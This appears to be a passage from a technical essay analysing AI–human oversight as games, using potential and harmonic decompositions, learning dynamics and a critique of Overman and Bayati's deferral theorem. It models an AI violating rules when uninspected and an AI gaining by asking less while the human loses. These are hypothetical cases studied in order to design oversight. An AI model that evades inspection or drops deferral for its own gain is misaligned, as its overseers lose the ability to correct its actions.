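The gains in the inspection game are 4, 8, 6 and 2. The harmonic part is 5 on each edge, which leaves a potential flow of −1, 3, 1 and −3. The squared gains sum to 120, and the harmonic part accounts for 100 of that, or about 83%.

The fitted potential is 0 at comply/trust, −1 at violate/trust, 2 at violate/inspect and 3 at comply/inspect. It is highest at comply/inspect, the cell that came closest to being an equilibrium in the original game.

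In the potential part, the AI prefers complying by 1 and the human prefers inspecting by 3, whatever the other player does. These two preferences explain the game's odd mixed equilibrium. With the harmonic part alone, both players would choose each action with equal probability. Adding the AI's mild preference for complying lowers the *human's* inspection rate from 50% to 40%, because less inspection is now enough to make the AI indifferent. Adding the human's stronger preference for inspecting lowers the *AI's* violation rate from 50% to 20%.

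Candogan and colleagues find a similar pattern in a version of rock-paper-scissors where each of the three pairings has its own stake. The harmonic part is ordinary rock-paper-scissors played for the average stake. The potential part is a preference for actions that can win more than they can lose.

### What the nonstrategic part decides

The nonstrategic part never affects anyone's choice, so it can't change where the game's equilibria are. It does affect how good they are for the players.

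In the prisoner's dilemma, two suspects each choose whether to stay silent or confess. Suppose each gets 2 if both stay silent and 1 if both confess. If only one confesses, that suspect gets 3 and the other gets 0. A suspect gains 1 by confessing, whatever the other does, so the number of suspects who confess is an exact potential. This potential is highest at the only equilibrium, where both confess, although both would do better if they stayed silent. Any two-by-two game that treats its players symmetrically has an exact potential, because each player's action has the same effect on the other's incentive.

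In this game, the nonstrategic part gives a suspect 2.5 when the other stays silent and 0.5 when the other confesses. Swapping those two numbers changes the payoffs as follows.

| First suspect / second suspect | Original | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Silent / silent | (2, 2) | (0, 0) |
| Silent / confesses | (0, 3) | (2, 1) |
| Confesses / silent | (3, 0) | (1, 2) |
| Confesses / confesses | (1, 1) | (3, 3) |

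Confessing still gains each suspect exactly 1. The potential and the equilibrium are unchanged, but the equilibrium is now the best outcome for both.

Candogan and colleagues prove that if a game has a pure equilibrium, one can keep its potential and harmonic parts and choose a new nonstrategic part so that the pure equilibria are exactly the Pareto-optimal cells. A cell is Pareto optimal if no other cell is better for one player without being worse for another. The inspection game can't have this property, since it has no pure equilibrium and every finite game has at least one Pareto-optimal cell. We therefore can't tell from a game's incentives alone whether its equilibria are good for anyone.

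In the asking game, the burden of being asked, q, belongs to the nonstrategic part. Suppose q rises from 1 to 10 because the requests keep interrupting the user's other work. The human's payoff at ask/oversee falls from 7 to −2, while play/trust still gives 0, so the human would now be better off if the AI never asked. But every gain in the table of moves stays the same, so ask/oversee is still an equilibrium, the fitted potential is still highest there, and the harmonic share is still 4%. A designer therefore can't judge from closeness to a potential game whether the requests are worth the trouble.

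### Potentialness

Bichler, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the convergence of game dynamics via potentialness*, turned the split into a single score, which they propose as a predictor of whether learning will settle. Let P be the size of the potential flow and H the size of the harmonic flow, where size means the square root of the sum of squared gains. Then

potentialness = P / (P + H).

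The score is 1 for an exact potential game and 0 for a harmonic game. It ranks games in the same order as the harmonic share, but the numbers are quite different because the score uses sizes instead of squared sizes. The asking game has a harmonic share of 4% and a potentialness of √90/(√90 + √4), or 0.83. The inspection game scores 0.31. Near the top of the scale, a tiny harmonic part lowers the score by several hundredths, so a score of 0.94 corresponds to a harmonic share of only 0.4%.

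Bichler and colleagues report a score of 0.94 for one version of the battle of the sexes, in which two people want to go out together but prefer different events. They give the prisoner's dilemma 1 and matching pennies 0. The Shapley game, a three-by-three game with no pure equilibrium, scores 0.36. Scores for a family of variations on matching pennies introduced by James Jordan range from 0 to 0.5, depending on the payoffs.

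They also generated a million random games for each of several sizes, drawing every payoff independently between 0 and 1. As they added players or actions, the average potentialness fell and the scores varied less.

The dimensions of the potential and harmonic parts explain why. When payoffs are random and independent, each part's average squared size is proportional to its dimension, the number of independent values needed to describe it. For two players with ten actions each, the potential part has dimension 99 and the harmonic part 81, so potentialness is near 0.53. For ten players with two actions each, the dimensions are 1,023 and 4,097, and potentialness is near 0.33. A game between one human and twenty agents with two actions each would have a potentialness of about 0.25.

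Real payoffs aren't random, though, and Bichler and colleagues found that potentialness in auctions and contests depends heavily on the structure of the payoffs. The all-pay auction, in which losing bidders also pay their bids, had the lowest potentialness of the economic games they tested. First-price and second-price auctions scored much higher, as did Tullock contests, in which a player's chance of winning equals their share of the total effort. The method needs a finite list of actions, so they limited bidders to evenly spaced bids, and the scores stabilized as the spacing became finer.

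First-price and second-price auctions had identical harmonic parts. Both give the prize to the highest bidder, and changing what the winner pays altered only the potential and nonstrategic parts. So the circular incentives in these auctions come from the rule for who wins.

Bichler and colleagues also found that private information raised potentialness in tests with two bidders and four possible bids, where each bidder knew only how much the prize was worth to them. The more values the prize could have, the higher the potentialness in every game. The all-pay auction also gained a pure equilibrium, which it lacks when everyone knows everyone's value. To keep the calculations manageable, they considered only strategies in which a bidder never bids less when the prize is worth more.

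### Other ways to split a game

An older method splits a two-player game into a common-interest part and a zero-sum part. In each cell, the common-interest part gives both players the average of their two payoffs. The remainder is the zero-sum part, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. This split seems to be what people have in mind when they ask how far an AI's interests match its user's, but it can rank games quite differently from the harmonic share. In the table below, the zero-sum share is the zero-sum part's fraction of the total squared payoffs.

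| Game | Harmonic share | Potentialness | Zero-sum share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0% | 1.00 | 32% |
| Asking game | 4% | 0.83 | 5% |
| Asking game with q = 10 | 4% | 0.83 | 50% |
| Asking game with shutdown | 54% | 0.48 | 96% |
| Inspection game | 83% | 0.31 | 68% |

The inspection game is further from a potential game than the shutdown case is when measured by harmonic share, but the shutdown case has more conflict when measured by zero-sum share. Raising q to 10 makes the zero-sum share ten times larger without changing any incentive.

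The two measures can differ because the zero-sum part includes nonstrategic payoffs. Candogan and colleagues give an extreme example, equivalent to a game in which each player can take 1 from the other. The payoffs always add up to zero, so the game is all conflict. But each player gains exactly 1 by taking, whatever the other does, so the number of players who take is an exact potential. The zero-sum share is also a weak measure of incentives because adding 100 to all of one player's payoffs would change it without changing anyone's incentives.

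*Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (Hwang and Rey-Bellet, 2016) removes the nonstrategic payoffs before separating common interest from conflict. When both players have the same number of actions, the remaining conflict is exactly the harmonic part. The paper also divides the potential part into preferences that don't depend on what the other player does and the players' common interest in coordinating.

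In the asking game, the common interest makes up 68% of the squared gains, the players' own preferences 28% and the conflict 4%. In the inspection game, the figures are 0%, 17% and 83%. The common interest is zero because the 10 that the human saves by catching a violation happens to equal what the AI loses by getting caught instead of getting away with it. The inspection game therefore has the same incentives as some zero-sum game, even though its payoffs don't add up to zero. Hwang and Rey-Bellet prove that two-player games of this kind almost always have a single equilibrium.

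The two methods give slightly different results when one player has more actions than the other, because Candogan and colleagues give more weight to the player with more actions. In the earlier example of the user who can skim, if skimming lowers the user's payoff by 1, the harmonic share is 3.6% by Candogan and colleagues' method and the conflict share is 4.1% by Hwang and Rey-Bellet's.

The way a modeller lists the actions can matter more than that. In *Decomposition of games*, Abdou, Pnevmatikos and colleagues (2019) took matching pennies and listed one player's "tails" twice. The game was essentially unchanged, but it now had a potential part, and its harmonic share works out at 91% instead of 100%. The same could happen in a model of oversight that counts two wordings of the same false report as two actions. Rescaling one player's payoffs also changes the split, just as it changes the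 cycle sum. Abdou and colleagues deal with both problems by attaching weights to the actions and payoffs. When an action appears twice, for instance, the copies share the weight of the original. Different weights can give different splits, so the modeller has to choose which weights to use.

Legacci, Mertikopoulos and Pradelski (2024), in *A geometric decomposition of finite games*, started from learning instead of from a network. In the learning rule they studied, players shift probability towards actions that have given higher payoffs. The probabilities move continuously, so the original Helmholtz decomposition is a natural way to split up that motion. Applied directly, it fails to identify even one player's choice between payoffs of 0 and 1 as a potential game, which it is by any definition. Legacci and colleagues fixed this by measuring distance so that a small change in the probability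 of a rarely used action counts for more.

With that change, every game splits into a potential part and an "incompressible" part. Under the incompressible part, a set of possible starting points keeps its volume as the players learn, so it can't shrink towards a single outcome. Legacci and colleagues proved that a game is incompressible if and only if it is harmonic, and that their split matches the one from the network, apart from nonstrategic payoffs. Their method therefore ranks games in the same order as the harmonic share, but it also shows how the harmonic part affects learning.

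## How far equilibria and learning drift in a nearly potential game

The closest potential game to the coding example keeps both of its pure equilibria, but the closest one to the shutdown case puts the equilibrium in the wrong cell, so a fitted potential can mislead. *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* (Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo, 2011) derives limits on the error for players who are still learning, and a similar limit holds for equilibria.

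### The largest gap

The harmonic share adds up the misfit over all moves. A guarantee about behaviour has to hold for every move, so Candogan and colleagues use the largest misfit instead. Their maximum pairwise difference, δ, is the largest gap, ignoring sign, between what a player gains from a move in one game and what they gain from the same move in the other, when only that player moves. If one game is a copy of the other with 1 added to every payoff, δ is zero because the gains are the same.

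To find the nearest potential game in this sense, choose the potential φ that makes the largest gap between a mover's gain and the change in φ as small as possible. This is a convex optimisation problem, so a solver can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. It needs one unknown for each cell and one for the gap. (Finding the nearest weighted or ordinal potential game is harder, because those problems aren't convex.)

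In a two-by-two game, δ = |D|/4, where D is the cycle sum, the total of the movers' gains on a trip round the four cells. The changes in any potential on that trip add up to zero, so the four gaps between gain and change in potential add up to D, and at least one must have size |D|/4 or more. Subtracting D/4 from every gain leaves gains that sum to zero, which a potential can match, so all four gaps can be exactly |D|/4 in size.

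A worked example in the paper confirms this. The gains around its four cells are 6, 4, −8 and 6, which add up to 8, so δ should be 2. In the nearest potential game that Candogan and colleagues give, the gains are 4, 2, −10 and 4. Each is 2 lower than in the original game, and they add up to zero.

In the asking game, δ is a quarter of the difference between b_H and b_A, so it is 1 in the coding example and 4 in the shutdown case. In the inspection game, D is 20 and δ is 5.

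Minimising the worst gap gives the same fitted potential as least squares in a two-by-two game, but the two can differ in larger games. In the earlier example, the user can trust, skim or read, and skimming gives each player half the gain from a correction. The least-squares fit misses the AI's gain by 1.2 when the user trusts and when the user reads. A different potential brings every gap down to 1, so δ is no larger than it was without skimming.

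### Equilibria carry over, with some slack

If no player can gain by switching alone in the nearby potential game, no player can gain more than δ by doing so in the real game, because each gain differs by at most δ between the two. An equilibrium of either game is therefore a δ-equilibrium of the other. This also holds for mixed strategies, because a gain between mixed strategies is an average of gains between definite actions.

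Every finite potential game has a pure equilibrium, so every finite game has a pure δ-equilibrium. In the inspection game, this δ-equilibrium is comply/inspect, where a player can gain at most 2 by switching actions, well within the bound of 5. In the shutdown case, the human can gain 2 by switching actions at play/oversee, and the bound is 4.

Errors in estimated payoffs have a similar effect. In their paper on splitting games, Candogan and colleagues prove that if two games' payoffs differ by at most ε₀ in every cell, an equilibrium of one is a 2ε₀-equilibrium of the other. The factor of two arises because a player's gain from switching is the difference between two payoffs, and each may be off by up to ε₀. If someone estimates every payoff in the coding example to within half a unit, each equilibrium of the estimated game is a 1-equilibrium of the real one.

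### Players who switch one at a time

The simplest learning rule is better response. At each step, a randomly chosen player switches to an action with a higher payoff, if there is one. Under best response, that player switches to the best action available. Candogan and colleagues prove that under either rule, play eventually stays among the hδ-equilibria of the real game, where h is the number of cells.

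The proof uses the cycle test. Play either stops at a pure equilibrium, which satisfies the bound, or keeps returning to the same cells. In the second case, suppose some player gains α on one of the moves. That move belongs to a loop of at most h steps, each of which is a gain for the player who moves. In the nearby potential game, the gains around the same loop add up to zero. The real gains exceed those by at most δ per step, so the real gains add up to at most hδ. Since none of them is negative, α is also at most hδ.

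In the coding example, h is 4 and δ is 1, so play ends among the 4-equilibria. The human can gain 8 by switching at ask/trust, and the AI can gain 5 by switching at play/oversee, which rules out both cells and leaves only the two true equilibria. In the inspection game, the bound is 4 × 5 = 20, but the largest gain in the table is 8, so the bound rules out none of the four cells.

The bound hδ is also uninformative in the shutdown case, where it is 16 and the largest gain is again 8. Learning still settles there, at play/trust, because the profitable moves can't form a loop. When hδ is large, this proof gives no guarantee, but learning may still converge.

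More players weaken the bound quickly. A game with one human and twenty agents, each with two actions, has about 2.1 million cells, so δ would have to be below about one two-millionth to guarantee that play ends among the 1-equilibria. Even adding the option of skimming raises the bound from 4 to 6, although δ stays at 1.

The choice of units can also weaken it, even though units don't affect better response. Candogan and colleagues offer a second version of the optimisation that finds the best scale for each player as well as the best potential. It doesn't allow multipliers below 1, because shrinking every payoff towards zero would make any game look nearly potential. In the coding example, multiplying the AI's payoffs by 10/6 reduces δ to zero, so better response must end at an exact equilibrium. Rescaling can't help with the inspection game, because every term in its cycle sum is positive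 and larger multipliers only increase δ.

The guarantee depends on players taking turns. Suppose the coding agent and its user start at ask/trust and switch at the same time, the agent to play and the user to oversee. Each then responds to the other's last action, which returns them to ask/trust. They can cycle like this forever, even when the game has an exact potential.

### Noisy players and players who remember

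People and trained models don't always pick the better action. In logit response, one player at a time revises its choice, picking each action with probability proportional to e^(u/τ), where u is the action's payoff. The player nearly always picks the best action when τ is small and chooses almost at random when τ is large.

In an exact potential game, the long-run probability of each cell is proportional to e^(φ/τ), so as τ shrinks, play concentrates where the potential is highest. Candogan and colleagues prove that in a nearly potential game, each cell's long-run probability differs from this formula by at most

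(e^(2δ(h−1)/τ) − 1) / (e^(2δ(h−1)/τ) + 1).

In the coding example, keeping this error below 0.1 requires a τ of about 30. A player that noisy would choose an action worth 8 more than the alternative only 57% of the time, so the formula is accurate only for players who hardly respond to their payoffs. A separate result shows that as τ goes to zero, play is among the 4hδ-equilibria. In the coding example these are the 16-equilibria, which again include every cell.

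In fictitious play, each player records how often the others have chosen each action and picks the best response to those frequencies. All the players move at once, but the record smooths out the kind of missed meeting described above. Let M be the number of players. Candogan and colleagues show that once play has gone on long enough, the nearby game's potential, evaluated at the recorded frequencies, rises whenever those frequencies are clearly outside the set of Mδ-equilibria. The potential can't rise forever, so the frequencies must keep returning to that set. They may leave it again, but in the long run the potential can't fall below its lowest value in the set.

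For one human and twenty agents, the factor M is only 21, compared with 2.1 million for h. But the conclusion with M is weaker, because it limits the potential and not the players' incentives to switch. In the coding example, the lowest potential among the 2-equilibria is −0.8, which occurs when the AI asks 40% of the time and the human never looks. Requiring a potential of at least −0.8 rules out only about 7% of the possible pairs of asking and looking frequencies.

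| Learning rule | General guarantee | Coding example | Inspection game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better or best response, one player at a time | Play ends among the hδ-equilibria | Only the two pure equilibria remain | Rules out nothing |
| Logit response, as τ goes to zero | Play concentrates on 4hδ-equilibria | Rules out nothing | Rules out nothing |
| Fictitious play | Potential stays at or above its lowest value among the Mδ-equilibria | Rules out about 7% of frequency pairs | Rules out nothing |

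Candogan and colleagues have a stronger result for fictitious play when the game has finitely many equilibria and δ is small enough. The frequencies of play then settle near a single equilibrium, within a distance that shrinks as δ does. How small δ must be depends on the game's payoffs. Fictitious play is also unaffected by units, so the coding example can again be rescaled into an exact potential game, where the frequencies converge to equilibrium. Logit response does depend on units, so this argument doesn't apply to it.

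When many agents work together, each may observe only a few others. Aydın, Arefizadeh and Eksin (2021), in *Decentralized Fictitious Play in Near-Potential Games with Time-Varying Communication Networks*, let players share their records only with their current neighbours. The same long-run guarantee holds if information from every player keeps reaching every other player within a bounded time. The potential may rise a little more slowly because some records are out of date.

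A human and an AI system are unlikely to learn in the same way, and Candogan and colleagues left open what happens when players use different learning rules. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues partly answered this question in *On Last-Iterate Convergence Beyond Zero-Sum Games* (2022). They studied mirror descent, in which each player repeatedly shifts some probability towards actions with higher payoffs and incurs a penalty for large shifts. Different players may use different penalties. In an exact potential game, with suitable penalties, the players reach an ε-equilibrium within a number of steps proportional to 1/ε². In a nearly potential game, the potential keeps rising until play is an equilibrium to within a constant times √δ, so cutting δ to a hundredth only cuts this bound to a tenth.

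All the bounds so far assume a finite list of actions, but attention often varies by degree. *Asymmetric Network Games* (2025) proves that some learning rules reach approximate equilibria when actions vary continuously. Its results are for "α-potential games", which in one-shot games are games with a maximum pairwise difference of α from a potential game.

### Small differences in payoff, large differences in behaviour

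Two games with almost the same payoffs can lead to very different behaviour. Candogan and colleagues give a pair of two-by-two games that differ in a single payoff, which is a tiny positive number θ in the first and −θ in the second. Better response settles at a pure equilibrium in the first game, but in the second it cycles through all four cells forever, including one where a player can gain 2 by switching strategy.

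This doesn't contradict their theorem, because δ between either game and its nearest potential game is about 1. The theorem requires a nearby potential game, and closeness to another well-behaved game isn't enough.

The shutdown case has the same weakness. If asking lowers the AI's payoff by only 0.01, profitable moves still end at play/trust. If a developer replaces that loss with a bonus of 0.01, no gain changes by more than 0.02, but play now follows the cycle described earlier for an agent rewarded for asking.

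Even when ε is very small, behaviour in an ε-equilibrium can differ from behaviour in an exact equilibrium. If requests aren't worth reading for the user and the agent loses only 0.01 by asking, then play/trust is an equilibrium and ask/trust is a 0.01-equilibrium. The agent's payoff is nearly the same in both, but under ask/trust the user bears the burden q of every request.

The bounds also don't determine which of several equilibria the players will reach. In the coding example, better response starting from ask/trust ends at play/trust if the AI revises first and at ask/oversee if the human does. When each is equally likely to go first, each outcome has a 50% chance, even though the human would gain 8 from moving and the AI only 1. Making δ smaller wouldn't change this.

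Logit response can favour one equilibrium because it concentrates where the potential is highest. But the general bound separates two cells only if their potentials differ by more than 4δ(h − 1). In the coding example that threshold is 12, and the fitted potential is only 5 higher at ask/oversee than at play/trust, so the bound doesn't separate them. The game's own payoffs give a clearer answer. A player can leave play/trust through a mistake that loses only 1 in payoff, while the smallest loss from a mistake that leads away from ask/oversee is 5. When mistakes are rare, the players therefore spend nearly all their time at ask/oversee, although they may take a long time to get there.

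### Learning when incentives run in circles

The bounds don't help with the inspection game, so how players learn in it needs a separate analysis. *No-regret learning in harmonic games* (Legacci, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2024) studies players who keep their regret low. Regret is how much more a player would have earned by using the best single strategy, chosen in hindsight, throughout. The players follow the regularised leader, which means each favours the actions with the highest total payoff so far, subject to a penalty that keeps the choice from becoming too extreme.

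They use a broader definition of a harmonic game, in which each action has a weight. A game is harmonic if, in every cell, the gains from the available moves add up to zero after each is multiplied by the weight of the action it leads to. The inspection game was 83% harmonic under the equal weights used earlier, but it is entirely harmonic with weights of 4 for complying, 1 for violating, 3 for trusting and 2 for inspecting. At comply/trust, for instance, violating gains the AI 4 with weight 1, and inspecting loses the human 2 with weight 2, so the products are 4 and −4. The weights are proportional to the probabilities in the mixed equilibrium.

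Legacci and colleagues prove that when players adjust continuously in a harmonic game, play keeps returning close to its starting point and never settles. Under a common rule for adjusting, one quantity stays constant. In the inspection game it is c⁴vt³i², where c, v, t and i are the probabilities of complying, violating, trusting and inspecting. If both players start at 50%, the violation rate therefore keeps swinging between about 3% and 52%, and the inspection rate between about 14% and 71%. Neither player has much regret, since each does about as well as any fixed strategy would have done.

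Learning in discrete steps can be worse. In matching pennies, with one common penalty, each step multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by 1 + 16η², where η is the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.1, the squared distance grows by 16% per step. Play spirals outwards until it reaches the edge of the strategy space, then cycles through best responses forever.

Looking ahead fixes this. Each player takes a trial step, finds out what the payoffs would be there, then goes back and uses those payoffs to take the real step. An "optimistic" version needs fewer payoff evaluations because it reuses the payoffs from the previous trial step to make the next one. Legacci and colleagues prove that with a low enough learning rate, play then converges to an equilibrium from any starting point in any harmonic game, and total regret stays below a fixed limit however long play continues. They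 conjecture that the convergence is fast.

In the inspection game, stable learning would stop the swings, but the AI would still violate 20% of the time at the resulting equilibrium.

The method also requires each player to know what every one of its actions would have earned on average. Legacci and colleagues leave the case of players who see only their own results as an open question. That case matters for oversight because a human who trusts a report usually doesn't find out what an inspection would have uncovered.

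This kind of convergence can also be fragile. Anagnostides and colleagues show that an arbitrarily small change to a zero-sum game can make optimistic gradient descent diverge. Their example allows strategies to be vectors of unlimited size, so it doesn't carry over directly to probabilities. But a two-by-two game is harmonic under suitable weights whenever its four strict gains form a cycle, so small errors in the inspection game's payoffs wouldn't undo the convergence guarantee, though the learning rate might need adjusting.

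Two other recent papers examine which mixed equilibria learning can reach. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (2025) covers players who move gradually towards a smoothed best response. It shows that one stability condition guarantees convergence to a mixed equilibrium, and that without a second, weaker condition, convergence can fail at any learning rate. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025) covers learning rules with extra internal memory. Such rules can reach isolated equilibria in which every player mixes over all their actions, but no single rule does so in every game. For some pairs of games played on different networks, any rule that is stable near the mixed equilibrium of one game is unstable near that of the other.

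### How well potentialness predicted convergence

Most games lie between these extremes, where the proofs give little guidance. Bichler and colleagues tested whether their potentialness score, the potential part's share of the combined size of the potential and harmonic parts, could predict whether learning converges in these games. They ran mirror descent on random games, with all players starting from an equal chance of every action and updating simultaneously. They counted a run as converged if, within 2,000 steps, every player's relative loss compared with their best payoff was at most one part in 100 million.

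Learning rarely converged in games that scored below 0.4, but it converged in most games that scored above 0.6. These results cover only games with at least one strict pure equilibrium, where every player would do worse by switching strategies alone. This learning rule can't settle anywhere else. Games with higher scores were also more likely to have such an equilibrium.

The second effect matters most in large games. As random games get larger, their chance of having a pure equilibrium approaches 63%, while their average potentialness falls. Many large games therefore have a pure equilibrium that learning rarely reaches.

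Bichler and colleagues repeated the test with 25 random starting points per game and found the same trend. But games with similar scores varied widely in how often they converged, so the score predicts the average over many games better than the result for any one of them.

Another experiment recombined the potential and harmonic parts of several auctions and contests in different proportions, using 100 random starting points for each mixture. Each game had its own threshold, above which a strict pure equilibrium existed and learning converged, and below which neither happened. The threshold was lower for games whose original potentialness was higher, so 0.4 and 0.6 aren't universal limits. The all-pay auction had the highest threshold. Learning didn't converge in the original version of that auction, but it did once bidders had private information about what the prize was worth to them.

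For two-by-two games, the earlier result that a harmonic share below 25% rules out improvement cycles gives a threshold close to 0.6, because that share corresponds to a potentialness above about 0.63. The coding example, at 0.83, is well above this threshold. The inspection game scores 0.31 and cycles. The shutdown case scores 0.48, where the experiments give no clear prediction, but learning does settle in that case.

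## The claim that a potential game protects the human

Results about learning show whether players' behavior settles, but not whether the human is better off when it does. A potential function leaves out the nonstrategic part of each payoff, so it can rise while one player becomes worse off. Overman and Bayati nevertheless prove that if the AI gains by asking less, the human doesn't lose. Their proof adds another assumption, which provides nearly all of the protection.

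### The premises

Overman and Bayati start with an already trained agent whose policy, the rule by which it proposes an action in each situation, never changes. The AI player is a layer around this agent that only decides whether to play or ask. The theorem therefore covers an AI that becomes more autonomous by asking less often, but not one that learns to propose different actions, such as harmful ones that look innocent when it asks about them.

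The human can't override the AI when it plays, so each dropped question removes all of the human's influence over that action.

The game runs over many steps. In each state, both players choose an action and receive a reward, and their actions help determine the next state. One state is permanent shutdown. A player's value is the expected total of its rewards, where a reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γᵗ. The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1, so later rewards count for less.

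The next premise is that this is a Markov potential game. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, define one as a game with a function Φ of the players' policies such that, from every starting state,

V(π, σ) − V(π′, σ) = Φ(π, σ) − Φ(π′, σ).

Here V is one player's value, π and π′ are any two policies that player could use, and σ is the other players' policies. The equation must hold for every player. It has the same form as the condition for an exact potential, with policies in place of single actions and long-run values in place of payoffs. Testing each state separately isn't enough, because the players' actions also affect which state comes next.

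It follows that each player's value splits into the shared potential and a private term:

V_AI = Φ + U_AI, where U_AI depends only on the human's policy

V_H = Φ + U_H, where U_H depends only on the AI's policy

The private term is the long-run counterpart of the nonstrategic component.

The last premise, the ask-burden assumption, is that U_H doesn't fall if the AI switches from ask to play in one state and changes nothing else. In an earlier version of their paper, Overman and Bayati argue that a human whose policy stays the same shouldn't benefit merely from getting more requests. In the current introduction, they say the assumption captures "the intuition that deferral is costly for the agent".

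### The proof

In the proof of Theorem 1, the AI switches from ask to play in one state and its value doesn't fall. The AI's private term depends only on the human's policy, which hasn't changed, so the AI's value changes by the same amount as Φ. The change in Φ therefore isn't negative. The human's value changes by the change in Φ plus the change in U_H. Since the ask-burden assumption ensures that the change in U_H isn't negative either, the human's value can't fall.

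Theorem 4 extends this to a series of switches. If the AI switches from ask to play one state at a time, and no switch lowers its value from the starting state, then no switch lowers the human's value from the starting state either. Theorem 1 measures values from the state where the switch happens, but its result also holds from the starting state because nothing changes until play reaches the switched state. Each player's gain from the start is therefore its gain at the switched state multiplied by the same discounted chance of getting there.

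Both theorems hold the human's policy fixed and cover only switches from ask to play.

### Which premise does the work

The ask-burden assumption looks like a minor condition on the private term. But under the potential assumption, the change in Φ equals the change in the AI's value, so

change in U_H = change in V_H − change in V_AI.

The ask-burden assumption is therefore equivalent to the condition that, when the AI switches from ask to play, the human's change in value is at least as large as the AI's. Overman and Bayati use the same identity in an appendix. Theorem 1 follows from this inequality alone, because if the human always gains at least as much as the AI, and the AI doesn't lose, then the human doesn't lose. Overman and Bayati need the potential only to define the private term in which they state the assumption.

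The asking game shows what the inequality requires. The human oversees with probability r. If the AI switches from ask to play, it saves a but gives up an average gain of r × b_A from corrections, so its payoff changes by a − r × b_A. The human no longer bears the burden q but gives up r × b_H, so the human's payoff changes by q − r × b_H. (The cost of overseeing, c, is the same either way.) The human's change minus the AI's is

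(q − a) + r(b_A − b_H).

An exact potential requires b_A = b_H, which removes the second term and leaves q − a. The ask-burden assumption then holds only if being asked burdens the human at least as much as asking burdens the AI. A potential doesn't guarantee this, because whether one exists doesn't depend on a or q.

Suppose both players gain 10 from a correction, and a = 6, q = 1, c = 2. The game has an exact potential.

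| Cell | AI's payoff | Human's payoff | Potential | Human's private term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| play/trust | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| play/oversee | 0 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| ask/trust | −6 | −1 | −6 | 5 |
| ask/oversee | 4 | 7 | 2 | 5 |

If the human reads half the requests, the AI averages −1 by asking and 0 by playing, so it gains 1 by not asking. The potential also rises by 1, from −2 to −1, but the human's average payoff falls by 4, from 3 to −1. The potential includes the 6 the AI loses by asking, while the human loses only 1 from being asked. The difference of 5 is the human's private term, which disappears when the AI stops asking.

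The human could prevent this by reading more requests, because the AI prefers to ask once r exceeds 0.6. But even reading every request doesn't help if a = 12, which might happen if a developer penalised the agent heavily for interrupting its user. The AI then gets at best −2 by asking, so it never asks. Even if the players start at ask/oversee, the AI gains 2 by switching to play, and the human drops from 7 to −2. The human can then recover only to 0, by switching to trust. The game still has an exact potential, which peaks at play/trust.

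Neither reason given for the ask-burden assumption rules out these cases. In them, asking does burden the human and lower the agent's payoff, but the agent loses more than the human does. When there is an exact potential, increasing the agent's loss from deferring makes the assumption harder to satisfy.

A potential isn't necessary for the protection either. If a and q are both 1, b_A is 10 and b_H is 6, the cycle sum is −4, so there is no exact potential. But when the AI drops a question, the change in the human's payoff minus the change in the AI's is 4r, which is never negative, so the AI can't gain at the human's expense. The protection can fail when b_H is larger than b_A, as in the standing coding example. There, if the human oversees 15% of the time, the AI gains 0.1 by not asking and the human loses 0.5.

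The ask-burden assumption also does not protect the human from an AI that asks too much. If both players again gain 10 from a correction, with a = 1 and q = 8, the assumption holds by a wide margin. But if the human reads half the requests, an AI that starts asking gains 4 while the human loses 3. With an exact potential, the human is protected in both directions, for every r, only if q = a.

### Conditions as specifications

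In their conference abstract, Overman and Bayati present the guarantee as following from the Markov potential structure and don't mention the ask-burden assumption. In their lay summary, they similarly rule out an AI that profits from greater autonomy while the human loses. The examples with a = 6 and a = 12 show that the potential structure alone doesn't guarantee this. They don't contradict the theorem in the paper, because it includes the assumption.

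Overman and Bayati treat their conditions as specifications that a designer can meet by choosing suitable costs and penalties, and don't assume that the conditions hold naturally.

This is reasonable for the AI's side of the game. A designer who trains the layer that chooses between play and ask can decide how much it loses by asking. In the example above, lowering a from 6 to 1 would make a equal to q and restore the protection. But the designer has much less control over the human's side, because nobody can set how tiring the requests are or how much the user needs the deleted files. The designer has to estimate these and copy them into the AI's reward, and the guarantee then applies to a human who matches the estimates. If a user finds requests less of a burden than the designer assumed, a may again exceed q.

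A designer could also aim directly for the inequality between the two changes in value, without requiring a potential. For one round of the asking game, setting a no higher than q and b_A no lower than b_H is enough. This is easier than matching b_A to b_H exactly, although the two players might then find it harder to settle on when to ask.

### When the only correction is shutdown

Overman and Bayati's strict-shutdown oversight is one way to meet the ask-burden assumption without giving both players the same reward. If the AI asks and the human oversees, the system always shuts down, which is worth zero to both players. The AI loses nothing by asking, every request burdens the human, and overseeing carries no separate penalty. The remaining condition, outcome value dominance, is that letting the proposed action go ahead is worth at least as much to the human as to the AI.

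Let v_H and v_A be those two values, including everything that follows from the action. A correction replaces them with zero, so b_H = −v_H and b_A = −v_A. The human's change minus the AI's, when the AI goes from ask to play, is then

q + r(v_H − v_A).

Neither part can be negative, so the human has the protection. Overman and Bayati prove this in an odd way, though. They begin by splitting the values into a potential and private terms. In a single round, an exact potential requires v_H = v_A, but their condition also allows v_H to be larger, in which case the potential they start from doesn't exist. The result still holds because the inequality follows from the payoffs without a potential.

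A more serious problem is that outcome value dominance excludes cases where the user needs an off switch. For example, the condition is violated if running the clean-up script is worth 6 to the agent but −10 to the user because of the deleted files. Where the condition does hold and the human sometimes oversees, the AI can gain by playing only if v_A is positive. Then v_H is positive too, so the human would rather let the action go ahead than shut the system down, and the protocol protects only corrections that the human would never want to make.

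### Safety under a shared reward

The paper's main construction gives both players the same reward. At each step, both lose λ if the action carried out is unsafe, a fixed amount if the AI asks, and another if the human oversees. The human needs to know which actions are unsafe, but not what reward the base agent originally learned from. Since the players' values are always equal, anything that benefits the AI benefits the human by the same amount. Theorem 1 is then true by definition, and the remaining theorems concern whether the shared reward leads to safe behaviour.

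Theorem 2 covers only joint policies that never allow an unsafe action. It assumes at least one such policy exists, which requires that the human's correction can produce a safe outcome. Overman and Bayati take the safe policy with the lowest expected cost of asking and overseeing, and prove that neither player can improve on it by changing only their own policy *in a way that keeps the joint policy safe*.

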